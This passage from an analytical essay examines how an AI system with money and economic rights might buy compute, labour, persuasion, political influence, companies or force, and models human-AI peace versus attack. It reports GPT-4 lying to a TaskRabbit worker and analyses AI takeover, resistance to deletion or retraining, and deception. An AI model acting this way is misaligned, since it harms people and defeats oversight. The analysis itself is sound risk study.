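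By 29 October 2026, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch AI gives no costs for these solutions, so they could reflect a better model, a much larger budget or both.

### Falling prices and rising bills

How much ability a sum of money buys also depends on when the system spends it. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate the cost of running several benchmarks. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because those models were larger and used more tokens on each question.

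If both trends continued, a job that costs $300 today would cost between $30 and $60 in a year at the same quality, or between $900 and $5,400 with the best model available by then. A lower price per token, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's, does not guarantee a smaller bill, because a newer model may use more tokens.

Higher spending therefore accounts for some apparent technical progress. Gundlach and colleagues found that about half of the improvement over time on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, was associated with rising costs.

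Which of the two trends matters more for an AI system's capacity to harm depends on the kind of harm. Some harms require only a fixed level of ability, such as enough to break into a small company's poorly defended network. The price of that ability falls every year, so the same savings buy more of it. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 almost always succeeded on the longest of its narrow hacking tasks with only 2.5 million tokens. Other harms require outmatching defenders who use the newest models, so an attacker would have to pay the rising price of frontier capability.

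Falling prices also complicate Omohundro's argument that a system has a reason to acquire resources early. A system may want money early, but if it does not need compute yet, it does better to wait before buying it, because processors will lose much of their value as cheaper ways of doing the same work appear.

### Training and research

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and can produce abilities that no amount of extra running time would give the old model. The gains are large, but each further gain of the same size takes more compute than the last. Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Their figures imply that ten times as much training compute adds about 15 points, and a hundred times as much adds about 30. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more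 than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that ran Anthropic's shop at a loss.

Better algorithms can produce the same gain with less compute, so a system might pay for research instead of more compute. Research is also expensive, because researchers have to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute in 2024 for the final training of models, and the other 90% for experiments. A system that could afford one large training run might therefore be unable to afford the experiments that make it worthwhile.

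METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, to test how much research an AI agent can do for a given sum. From interviews with contestants, METR estimated that each 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. It then gave AI agents budgets of more than $10,000 and looked for the point at which people would have achieved more with the same money. That point was between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made modest improvements.

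Running an agent twice does not double the gain, even if the agent beats people on a $1,000 budget. According to METR, this is because an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, and the first run has already made them. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR's setup was wasteful, but METR doubts that a cheaper setup would have raised the best results much. The models in this test are older than GPT-6 Astra, which may be able to find improvements that they could not.

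### Whether improvement can sustain itself

A system that pays for research might hope that the improved system will do better research, which will improve it further. Cunningham and colleagues work out when this loop would keep accelerating without additional people or compute. The condition is

r × e × c > 1

- *r* is the percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% growth in research effort. Efficiency here means how little training compute a given level of ability requires.
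- *e* is the proportional increase in research effort from a one-point rise in the capabilities index.
- *c* is the number of points that the index gains as efficiency improves, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that *r* is about 1 and *c* about 6.5. With these values, the loop sustains its own acceleration if *e* is more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. For that to happen, a model that scores one point higher must make research at least 15% more productive.

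Their rough estimate for recent models is 9% a point, which they get by spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points. The fourfold figure comes from Anthropic staff, who reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. The product is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. Because this is below 1, each improvement leads to a proportionally smaller one, and progress slows unless someone adds people or compute.

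The staff were judging their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think that fourfold is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, the figure would be about 4% a point. The threshold is also uncertain. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold. With the same growth in research effort, the tenfold estimate would lower the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% figure would exceed. The evidence therefore suggests that AI research by AI systems does not yet sustain its own acceleration, but the margin for error is small. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect of better models on research to keep growing, though a shortage of compute for experiments could hold it back.

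A system below the threshold can still buy improvement, but it has to keep paying for it. The improvement itself might bring in the money. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic loop in which better models earn more revenue, which pays for more compute, as already happens at AI companies. An AI system that owned its earnings could start a similar loop, though with far less money.

### What money does not remove

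The supply of chips and electricity limits how much computing power even a very rich buyer can get. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. But the number of chips in any given month is nearly fixed, so one buyer can have more only if others have less. This would not affect a system with $1 million, but a system with a tenth of the world's wealth would drive up the price of what it bought.

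Building more capacity takes time and permission. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and cancellations over three years totalled $85 billion, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite from *The Economist*. A rich buyer can offer residents more compensation, but it still depends on officials for permits.

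Suppliers can also ask who their customer is. At present, an AI system would have to rent processors through a person's or company's account, which the supplier could close if it objected to how the account was being used or by whom. Economic rights would let the system hold an account in its own name. Suppliers could still refuse to serve it, because the right to contract that Salib and Goldstein propose covers only willing counterparties. The system could look for a smaller supplier that asks fewer questions, but that supplier would probably have less capacity.

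The third obstacle is access to the system's own weights. The developer usually keeps them private and sells only the use of the model. A system whose weights are private can buy its own running time like any other customer, but it cannot retrain itself or move to other processors without the developer's consent. The developer can also withdraw the model from sale. A developer that earns billions from a model has little reason to sell the weights and would not do so for $1 million.

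The system could instead build on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Gundlach and colleagues put such models a few months to a year behind the frontier, and often found them to be the best value at low and middle prices. Retraining one costs far less than training a frontier model from scratch. But the result would be a different system, which might not share the buyer's goals. The system that searches for primes, for example, might pay to train a more capable successor that then uses the processors for something else.

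## How wealth buys influence, labour and force

More compute does not give an AI system the ability to do physical work, a legal identity or allies in government. A capable system might get some of these for free by asking for help, deceiving people or threatening them. Money adds a good deal to these methods when the system needs workers, but surprisingly little when it is trying to win a general election.

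### Paid human labour

AI systems can already get people to do small jobs for them. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the evaluators who later became METR had the model ask a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. The lie overcame the worker's suspicion, but TaskRabbit workers charge a fee, so a model without money would have needed someone willing to do the job for free.

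Money mainly makes human help more dependable. An employee has a reason to come back the next day, while a volunteer can lose interest and a person under threat can go to the police. If AI systems had economic rights, people would be more willing to work for them because they could sue for unpaid wages. At $25 an hour, for example, $1 million pays for 40,000 hours, or 20 full-time employees for a year. An hour of GPT-6 Astra's time costs less, so a system would probably hire people only for work its copies cannot do, such as repairing equipment or meeting an official in person.

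Employees can contribute to a harmful project without understanding it. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995. Ordinary members helped staff its weapons facilities, probably often without knowing what the facilities were for. About a dozen people close to the leader carried out the attacks. They were implicated in earlier crimes, which made it hard for them to leave.

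An employer cannot rely on wages alone to keep a hired criminal loyal. No court will enforce a contract to commit a crime, so the criminal can take the money and inform the police. Gangs still manage to employ criminals by relying on violence and reputation, but a new employer has neither. An AI system would therefore find it much easier to hire people for a hundred tasks that look innocent than for one that is obviously criminal.

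### Persuasion

A system that cannot pay people might persuade them to help. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

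| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. The coaching cut the AI's lead by about a third.

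The AI's lead disappeared only when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to a debater's length and pace, about 50 words every minute and a half instead of nearly 300 at once. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a real £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

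Most of the effect on opinions was temporary. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders was too small to detect. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1, and their earlier conversations had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

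A persuasive system therefore needs many people to talk to it, perhaps repeatedly, and money can buy their attention. The participants earned about £12 an hour, so 14 minutes of attention cost £2.80. The AI's side of a typical conversation, about 1,800 words, would cost well under a dollar even at GPT-6 Astra's prices. £1 million would pay about 357,000 people for one conversation each, which might leave their opinions two points different from what they would otherwise have been. A popular free chatbot could reach more people for less, although few would choose to spend 14 minutes reading arguments about government policy.

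Hackenburg and colleagues point out that online material varies far more in how widely it is seen than in how persuasive it is, so exposure may matter more for mass persuasion. Rivals can also use persuasive AI. A developer can decide which positions its model will argue for, so a system that depends on its developer might be unable to persuade people on its own behalf.

### Political spending

Campaigns already buy attention on a large scale, but most research suggests they gain little from it. Candidates who spend more tend to win more votes, but donors also prefer to give to likely winners. To separate these effects, the economist Steven Levitt compared US House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. He found in 1994 that changes in their spending had very little effect on the result.

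The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reached a similar conclusion from 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate was that canvassing and advertising have no effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. But they found effects in primaries and votes on ballot measures, where voters cannot simply follow their party.

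Studies of lobbying find larger returns. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz (2009) estimated that firms lobbying for an American tax break on profits brought home from abroad saved more than $220 for every dollar they spent on lobbying. That is probably far above the usual return, because this lobbying succeeded. Karam Kang (2016) studied energy legislation, including proposals that failed, and found that lobbying changed a policy's chances only slightly. The average return was still more than 130%, because the policies were worth so much to the firms. If a law is worth $1 billion to a company, raising its chance of passing by one percentage point is worth $10 million.

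The AI industry's spending on the 2026 US elections fits this research fairly well. Its largest political group, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. According to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), Leading the Future had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First Action, a rival group that favours more government oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

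The super PAC Leading the Future wanted a single national approach to AI regulation, but its advertisements did not have to mention AI. *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a plan to talk about subjects voters cared about more, such as immigration and the economy. The cryptocurrency industry used the same method in 2024.

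The two biggest AI networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and only 5% of their direct spending on contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had supported AI regulation. An affiliate of Leading the Future spent over $8 million against him, and he lost.

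The general election went less well for the industry. Two committees spent $4.8 million on a Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* credits a six-figure advertising campaign for Republican Laurie Buckhout's victory in a crowded North Carolina primary. She lost the general election in November. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that most of the network's candidates in competitive races lost, and that most of its money had gone to candidates who already expected to win. The network's overall success rate is therefore poor evidence that its spending worked.

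This money may also affect legislation without changing an election result. A legislator who watched the campaign against Bores might decide that a bill on AI was not worth the trouble, and nobody would record the spending as the reason. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, accuses Leading the Future of trying to intimidate lawmakers in this way. Conspicuous spending can also provoke opposition. HR NEWS reports that the networks cut back sharply once the public's hostility to data centres and AI became clear.

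An AI system without money could write speeches and send messages to voters, but it could not pay for television time or postage. With $1 million, it could have paid for about an eighth of the campaign against Bores. It would probably get more for its money by lobbying over a planning permit or an obscure tax rule, where few voters pay attention and a small change could be worth a lot to the system.

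### Owning companies

Buying a company is a quick way to obtain employees, premises, suppliers and bank accounts. An AI system might also run a company without owning any of it. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that managers usually have much more practical control than shareholders. Managers know the business, while shareholders who own small pieces of many companies have little reason to study any one of them. Millidge expects owners' control to weaken further when the managers are AI systems that think faster than the owners.

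If that is right, shares would add little to the everyday power of an AI system that already manages the company. They would mainly make its position more secure. Claudius ran a shop, but Anthropic could close it at any time. An AI system with most of the voting shares could choose the directors, and only a court or a government could force it out.

An AI system might also be a more attentive shareholder than a person. It could assign a copy of itself to each of a thousand companies to read every report and attend every meeting. This would cost little compared with the value of the shares.

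An AI system would increase its capacity to harm most by buying companies on which others depend. A system that owned a data centre would not need a supplier willing to rent it processors, and it could refuse to rent its own to a rival. A newspaper would give it an audience. These purchases would be expensive and easy to see, though, and regulators in many countries can block foreign or anticompetitive takeovers. The human staff could also resign or alert the authorities, at least while the company still needed them.

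### The East India Company

Private organisations have sometimes used their wealth to raise armies. The English East India Company began as a trading business in 1600, when Elizabeth I granted it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. For more than a century, its armed men mostly guarded its trading posts. According to the National Army Museum, its armies started to grow in the 1740s, as the rivalry between Britain and France spread to India. At Buxar in 1764, about 7,000 Company troops defeated an enemy force of nearly 40,000.

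The Mughal emperor then gave the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal. According to Open's *The First Predator*, 250 clerks and 20,000 Indian soldiers effectively ruled the province within a few years. The taxes paid for more soldiers, who conquered more land to tax. By 1803 the Company had an army of about 260,000, twice the size of Britain's.

Even the East India Company's army was not self-financing. In 1803 the Company's Indian revenue was about £13.5 million and its expenses were about £14 million, according to the encyclopedia article *East India Company*. The British state helped by hiring out regular army regiments, which the Company used alongside its own troops and navy (Cartwright, *The Armies of the East India Company*). The government had good reason to help, because the Company at its height handled almost half of Britain's trade, according to National Geographic.

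The Company lost its power when it lost this support. In 1857 many of the Indian soldiers in its Bengal Army rebelled, and the next year the British government took over its territories. The Company had hired a quarter of a million men, but it could neither guarantee their obedience nor resist the state that had authorised it.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo also used its money to try to build an arsenal, but without state backing. The cult grew out of a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Bleek reports that the cult spent millions of dollars on its unconventional weapons and bought a military transport helicopter from the former Soviet Union. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical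 doctor.

Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, hoped to hasten the apocalypse. The cult spent millions of dollars on the 1990 parliamentary election but won only a token number of votes, and this defeat seems to have turned it towards starting the apocalypse itself. Its biological attacks apparently harmed nobody. Its worst attack, with the nerve agent sarin in 1995, killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

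Secrecy greatly hampered Aum. The cult avoided legitimate suppliers because the police might trace its purchases. In 1990 the police, who did not know about the weapons, arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land deal, and the cult dismantled its facilities because it expected a raid. The Company, by contrast, could recruit and buy openly because two governments had recognised its right to operate.

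Aum also made poor use of its experts. Asahara set priorities according to his own wishes, and the cult moved between projects such as earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space. Bleek stresses that its specialists lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing a job and cannot get from a textbook. The cult repeatedly started the next stage of a project before the previous one had worked. It also had only about five years between its first biological attacks and the arrest of its leaders, whereas the Company drew on European military training and had well over a century to build its organisation before Buxar.

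Two cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that wealthy owners can buy force most easily when they have official permission. Modern states rarely permit private armies. The Company also expanded while Mughal authority was breaking up, which would be hard to repeat in most countries today. A rich AI system might do better by making itself useful to a government that already has an army than by trying to raise its own.

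An AI system might be better placed than Aum in the other respects. A capable system could supply its own technical expertise and keep working on one plan for decades. Bleek warns that future human groups may also be less inept than Aum. Economic rights would let an AI system trade openly and avoid some of the problems of secrecy, though open purchases are easier to monitor and forbid. Money matters much more for force that requires factories, fuel and people willing to fight than for computer attacks, which were cheap in AISI's tests.

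### Losing power without an attack

People could also lose power without anyone attacking them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well largely because they need people. If AI systems took over most of the work, that need would weaken, and institutions could drift away from human interests even if no AI system was trying to seize power.

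In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Companies make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people get their money from work. If AI did the work, wages would shrink, and companies would have more reason to serve whoever received the income instead.

Governments also depend on people. They need taxpayers, so they have a reason to keep the population educated and productive, and they need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and can ignore its citizens. If its security forces were automated, the AI-funded state would also have less to fear from protests. Elections might continue but have less and less influence on what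 the government did.

Using one institution to repair another may not work. Kulveit and colleagues argue, for example, that if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone a generous income, citizens would depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer rely on their taxes. Companies could also use their wealth to shape laws and attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

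The state would still stop needing most citizens even if AI systems owned nothing and human shareholders owned all of them. Giving AI systems economic rights would make the problem worse in one respect. They would receive some of the profits and pay some of the taxes, and a government that depended on those taxes would have a reason to listen to them, as governments now listen to large employers.

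The rentier comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a healthy democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before it found the oil. That is mildly encouraging for countries that are already democratic. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. People who were losing their jobs and influence might interrupt it. The cancelled data centres and the 2026 elections show that voters can still hinder a rich industry, though partly because politicians still need them.

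### Whether a peaceful decline would be bad

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people keep their wealth or even grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the absolute case, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

Matthew Barnett argues in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* that people could lose power relative to AI systems and still do well. His example is the European landowning aristocracy, which lost its dominance during the Industrial Revolution. Many aristocrats nevertheless became richer, because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense and they could invest in it. Barnett also thinks that sophisticated AI systems may deserve freedom for their own sake, so a future in which they have most of the power need not be a moral loss.

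Barnett's argument depends heavily on the word "peaceful". He excludes cases in which AI systems steal people's wealth, ruin the climate or strip people of their legal rights. With those cases excluded, people could be well off almost by definition. The harder question is whether a decline would stay peaceful once people could no longer defend their interests. Barnett argues that AI systems with legal freedoms would have good reason to keep it peaceful.

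The aristocrats were also safer than people might be, because the industrialists who replaced them were human and needed the same food, clean air and physical safety. An AI system doesn't need food or clean air, and might gain more from using farmland for something else.

### Whether owning capital would protect people

Millidge disputes the common reply that people would keep control because they would own the capital and could live on dividends and rents while AI systems did the work. The argument draws on the same history that Barnett uses. The aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and much of the political power, and still lost its position within a century or two.

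One reason was that the most valuable kind of capital changed from land to factories and railways. Landowners could in principle have bought a share of everything new, but much of the growth came from young businesses that outsiders could not easily invest in, as with start-ups today. Investors also cannot tell exactly what a new business is worth, so some of the gains go to its founders and managers. If they were AI systems, they could build up capital of their own even if people had owned everything at the start.

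Small losses to newcomers compound. If newcomers receive 1% of the value in each round of growth, the original owners' share after *n* rounds is 0.99^n, which falls below half after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks incumbents have probably kept less than half of the value per round in practice. If they kept exactly half, their share would be about 3% after five rounds. Rapid growth would shorten the rounds.

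Christiano's simple model gives the opposite result because it assumes that owners who reinvest earn the average return, while Millidge expects human owners to miss the fastest-growing parts of the economy. Millidge's calculation also leaves out taxes and gifts, which could return some of the newcomers' gains to people.

A commenter on Barnett's essay raises a different objection. The commenter argues that newcomers overtook the aristocracy because they could earn good wages, whereas AI systems would earn barely enough to cover their running costs unless the law intervened. People start with all the wealth, so on this view they would keep it. Competition among copies of an AI system could plausibly keep wages that low, but AI systems that founded or managed companies could profit without high wages.

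Even if capital protected its owners, it would not protect most people, who own little and live mainly on their wages. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* predicts that labour-replacing AI will entrench people who are already powerful and give society less reason to care about everyone else. The two essays differ on what would happen to today's rich, but both predict that most people would lose influence.

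Millidge thinks that people would probably live much better than they do now, and that their political power would outlast their economic power, perhaps by a long time. He still wants to prevent the decline in human power, and his remedy is close to the opposite of giving AI systems economic rights. He would prohibit populations of AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs, but allow AI tools that work under human instructions.

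The hope of living on dividends and Barnett's scenario of peaceful decline both assume that someone will keep enforcing human property rights. A shareholder might own a great deal on paper, but all of it would depend on courts and police that no longer needed human staff or taxes from humans. AI systems might still have an incentive to keep those courts reliable if they used the same property rules among themselves.

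## Trade as a reason for peace between humans and AI systems

An AI system that could take people's property by force might still choose not to if it expected to gain more by trading with them. Salib and Goldstein model this choice as a game and conclude that, after 1,667 small trades, the AI gains more from peace than from even a successful attack. That number depends on a doubtful assumption about what an attacker keeps. Without that assumption, trade can still be a reason for peace, but only while future trade is worth more than an attack would bring.

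### The attack game

In the game, humans and AI systems each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to attack or ignore the other. An attack is anything that stops the other side from pursuing its goals. Humans could attack an AI system by shutting it down or retraining it, for example. Attackers aim to win permanently, because an opponent who survives could strike back.

| What the two sides do | AI systems' payoff | Humans' payoff |
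| --- | --- | --- |
| Both ignore | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Only the AI systems attack | 5,000 | 0 |
| Only the humans attack | 0 | 5,000 |
| Both attack | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If only one side attacks, it gets everything that survives. The attack destroys some resources, so the total falls from 6,000 to 5,000. If both sides attack, the total falls to 2,000. If humans ignore the AI systems, the systems get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring humans. If humans attack, the systems get 1,000 by attacking and 0 by ignoring humans. Attacking is better for the systems in both cases, and the same is true for humans, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma like the sale without a contract.

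Salib and Goldstein give a commercial explanation for why people would attack a system that is leaving them alone. A company owns all of its system's time and earnings, so it loses any compute that the system spends on its own goals. A system whose goals overlap with the company's by 40% is worth much less to it than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. The company gets the whole benefit of replacing the system, while other people bear much of the danger if the system resists. Threatening to punish resistance would not deter a system that already expects to be deleted, because it has nothing more to lose.

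The payoffs are based on the assumption that attacking first brings a large advantage. If an attack did so much damage that a lone attacker ended up with only 2,500, each side would do better to ignore an opponent that was ignoring it, and peace would be possible without any new rights. Salib and Goldstein accept that the real situation might be like this. It might also be a game of chicken, in which mutual attack is so bad that each side would rather give way. They choose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest of these games to escape. This makes it a demanding test of their proposal, but it also means that conflict is the default in their model because of the payoffs they assumed.

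### A right not to be deleted

The simplest remedy would be to promise AI systems that nobody will delete them or change their goals without their consent. This would give them negative rights, meaning rights against particular harms, but would not let them earn or own anything. An owner could still make a system spend all its time on the owner's projects.

Salib and Goldstein adjust the game to test this. Humans now choose between exploiting the AI system and ignoring it, and the system chooses between attacking and obeying. Because the law penalises the worst treatment, a system that obeys while humans exploit it gets 1,500 instead of 0, and humans get 3,500 instead of 5,000. The system then prefers obeying to attacking, which would bring it 1,000, and humans prefer exploiting an obedient system to ignoring it, which would bring them 3,000. The result is peaceful, but strangely, humans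 would put themselves in danger by becoming kinder. If they stopped exploiting the system, it could get 5,000 by attacking them and only 3,000 by obeying.

This peace also depends on the exact payoffs. Let *P* be what a lone attacker gets in the original game, and let *x* be the amount that negative rights transfer from humans to the system. The system obeys only if *x* is more than 1,000, and humans keep exploiting only if their remaining payoff, *P* − *x*, is more than 3,000. Both conditions can hold only if *P* is more than 4,000. Salib and Goldstein give the example of *P* = 3,999, for which no transfer works, although the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

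Even a payoff of 5,000 from exploiting an AI system may not be enough to make humans prefer exploitation. In the adjusted game, a system that attacks its exploiters gets 1,000, the same as when both sides attack. But owners who are only putting a system to work are probably less prepared for a fight than owners who are trying to destroy it, so a surprise attack might get the system more, say 2,500. Humans would then have to transfer more than 2,500 to keep it obedient, which would leave them with less than 2,500, and they would prefer to stop exploiting it.

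The other weakness of negative rights is that AI systems might not trust humans to keep them. Whatever these rights give a system, they take from its owner, so the system might expect humans to repeal them once the owner's losses grew large, especially if humans feared that the system was growing stronger. Salib and Goldstein think economic rights are more credible because humans also profit from respecting them. That is a real difference, but a government could still be tempted to confiscate AI systems' savings, and it would gain more as those savings grew.

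### Many small trades

Salib and Goldstein rely on ordinary trades, such as the vaccine bargain, because no court could enforce a promise not to attack. Each trade is worth 3 to each side, as it was for the buyer and seller with a contract.

Each round of trade earns each side 3, far less than the 5,000 that an attack could bring, but trade can be repeated, while a successful attack leaves nobody to trade with. In the combined game, the two sides choose between trading and attacking in every round, and the game continues until someone attacks. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has earned 5,001. Salib and Goldstein conclude that trade then has a higher payoff than any other strategy, so each side can trust the other to keep trading out of self-interest. They describe the numbers as schematic and leave out discounting, the tendency to value a payoff less the longer it takes to arrive,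 which they say would only increase the number of rounds required.

### What an attacker keeps

In this game, an attacker ends up with a total of 5,000 no matter how long it has been trading, because the payoff from attacking replaces its earnings from trade instead of adding to them. A system that has earned 4,998 from 1,666 trades would gain only 2 more by attacking, which is less than it would gain from one more trade.

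Salib and Goldstein make the same assumption in their article's appendix, with smaller numbers. Their game lasts three rounds, and in each round a successful trade adds 4 to each side's earnings. A side that attacks alone ends with 10, and if both attack, each ends with 2. Three trades earn each side 12, more than the 10 from attacking alone, so both sides trade to the end.

Suppose instead that an attacker keeps what it has earned. After two trades it has 8, and a successful attack in the last round would bring its total to 18. Each side would therefore attack in the last round. Expecting this, each would attack in the second round, since there would be no later trade to protect. The same reasoning applies to the first round, so trade would never begin.

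A more realistic assumption is that an attacker keeps most of its gains from past trade. War might destroy an AI system's savings, but it cannot undo a search for primes that the system has already paid for and finished. Nor would an attack on AI systems take away the protection that people have already had from a vaccine. If so, only the prospect of future trade can deter either side from attacking, and the 1,667th round has no special importance.

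The value of future trade depends on the discount factor δ, which is how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. If trade continues indefinitely, its value is

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

This reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. How patient a player must be depends on how often it trades. A player that values a payoff a year from now at 95% of the same payoff today needs about 86 trades a year, because 0.9994 to the 86th power is about 0.95.

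The player must also consider the chance that trade will end for some other reason. A newer model might take over a system's customers, for example, or a government might ban the trade. The table adds this risk to the 5% discount.

| Yearly chance that trade ends anyway | Trades needed each year | Yearly gains as a share of what an attack brings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 86 | 5% |
| 5% | 171 | 10% |
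| 20% | 458 | 27% |
| 50% | 1,241 | 74% |

The numbers of trades mean little by themselves, because the payoffs of 3 and 5,000 are invented. It is more useful to compare the yearly gains from trade with what a system could seize. To prefer trade, a system that expected to trade forever would need yearly gains worth about a twentieth of what it could seize. A system with an even chance of losing its business within the year would need about three-quarters. A model that expected its developer to replace it soon would therefore have little reason to protect future trade, unless it shared its successor's goals.

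The game probably undervalues peace in one respect. Two sides that ignore each other get 3,000 each from using their own resources. Salib and Goldstein leave this option out of the combined game and count only the gains from trade, although a side that trades peacefully can presumably still use its own resources. If peace is worth 3,000 plus the gains from trade, future trade needs to be worth only 2,000 to match an attack. With a 5% discount and no other risk, 35 trades a year would be enough.

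Treating humans as a single player can make trade look like a stronger reason for peace than it is. Patients benefit from an AI system's vaccines, but the developer or government that decides whether to shut the system down may receive little of that benefit. Salib and Goldstein follow a long tradition of modelling countries as single players. They also argue that law makes this assumption more realistic, because police and judges mostly act together to enforce the law. But a developer that lost money because its old model was trading independently might lobby for a shutdown even if people as a whole gained from the trade.

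### When the prize grows

Salib and Goldstein expect the wealth from long-run trade to become astronomical. But if trade makes both sides richer, each side will also have more wealth that the other could seize.

Suppose future trade is worth 10,000 and an attack would initially bring 5,000. Each side still gains 3 from every trade, as before, and an attacker could seize half of the other side's accumulated gains. Each trade therefore adds 1.5 to what an attack would bring, and after 3,333 trades an attack would bring as much as future trade is worth. These figures imply about 171 trades a year, so this would take a little over 19 years.

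The peace might break down much sooner. If both sides knew the date when attacking would become worthwhile, each would want to strike just before the other. Each would foresee this and plan to strike earlier still. Salib and Goldstein note that trade is an equilibrium only if the number of rounds is not fixed in advance, and a known date for war has the same effect as a known last round. Nobody would know the date exactly, which would weaken this reasoning but would not make the growing prize less tempting.

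Growth is much less dangerous if the gains from trade grow as well. Suppose that the yearly gains and the prize both grow by 3% a year. If the player discounts the future by 5% a year, gains of about 2% of the prize would be enough to keep the peace, compared with 5% when neither grows, because the player expects the gains to keep growing. The effect of trade on safety therefore depends on whether its yearly value keeps up with the wealth it creates.

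Salib and Goldstein accept that trade in resources alone benefits both sides only until each resource belongs to whoever values it most. People own nearly all the world's computers today and could sell compute to AI systems for some time. Once AI systems had bought all they wanted, they would need another reason to trade, most likely to obtain human labour.

### Trust

Even if trade is worth more than a successful attack, the two sides might still fight. A side that offers to trade while the other attacks gets 0, but it would get 1,000 by fighting back. Mutual attack is therefore still a Nash equilibrium, as is mutual trade. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can each catch a hare alone but can catch a stag only together. Hunting the stag, like trading, is worthwhile only if the other side is likely to do the same.

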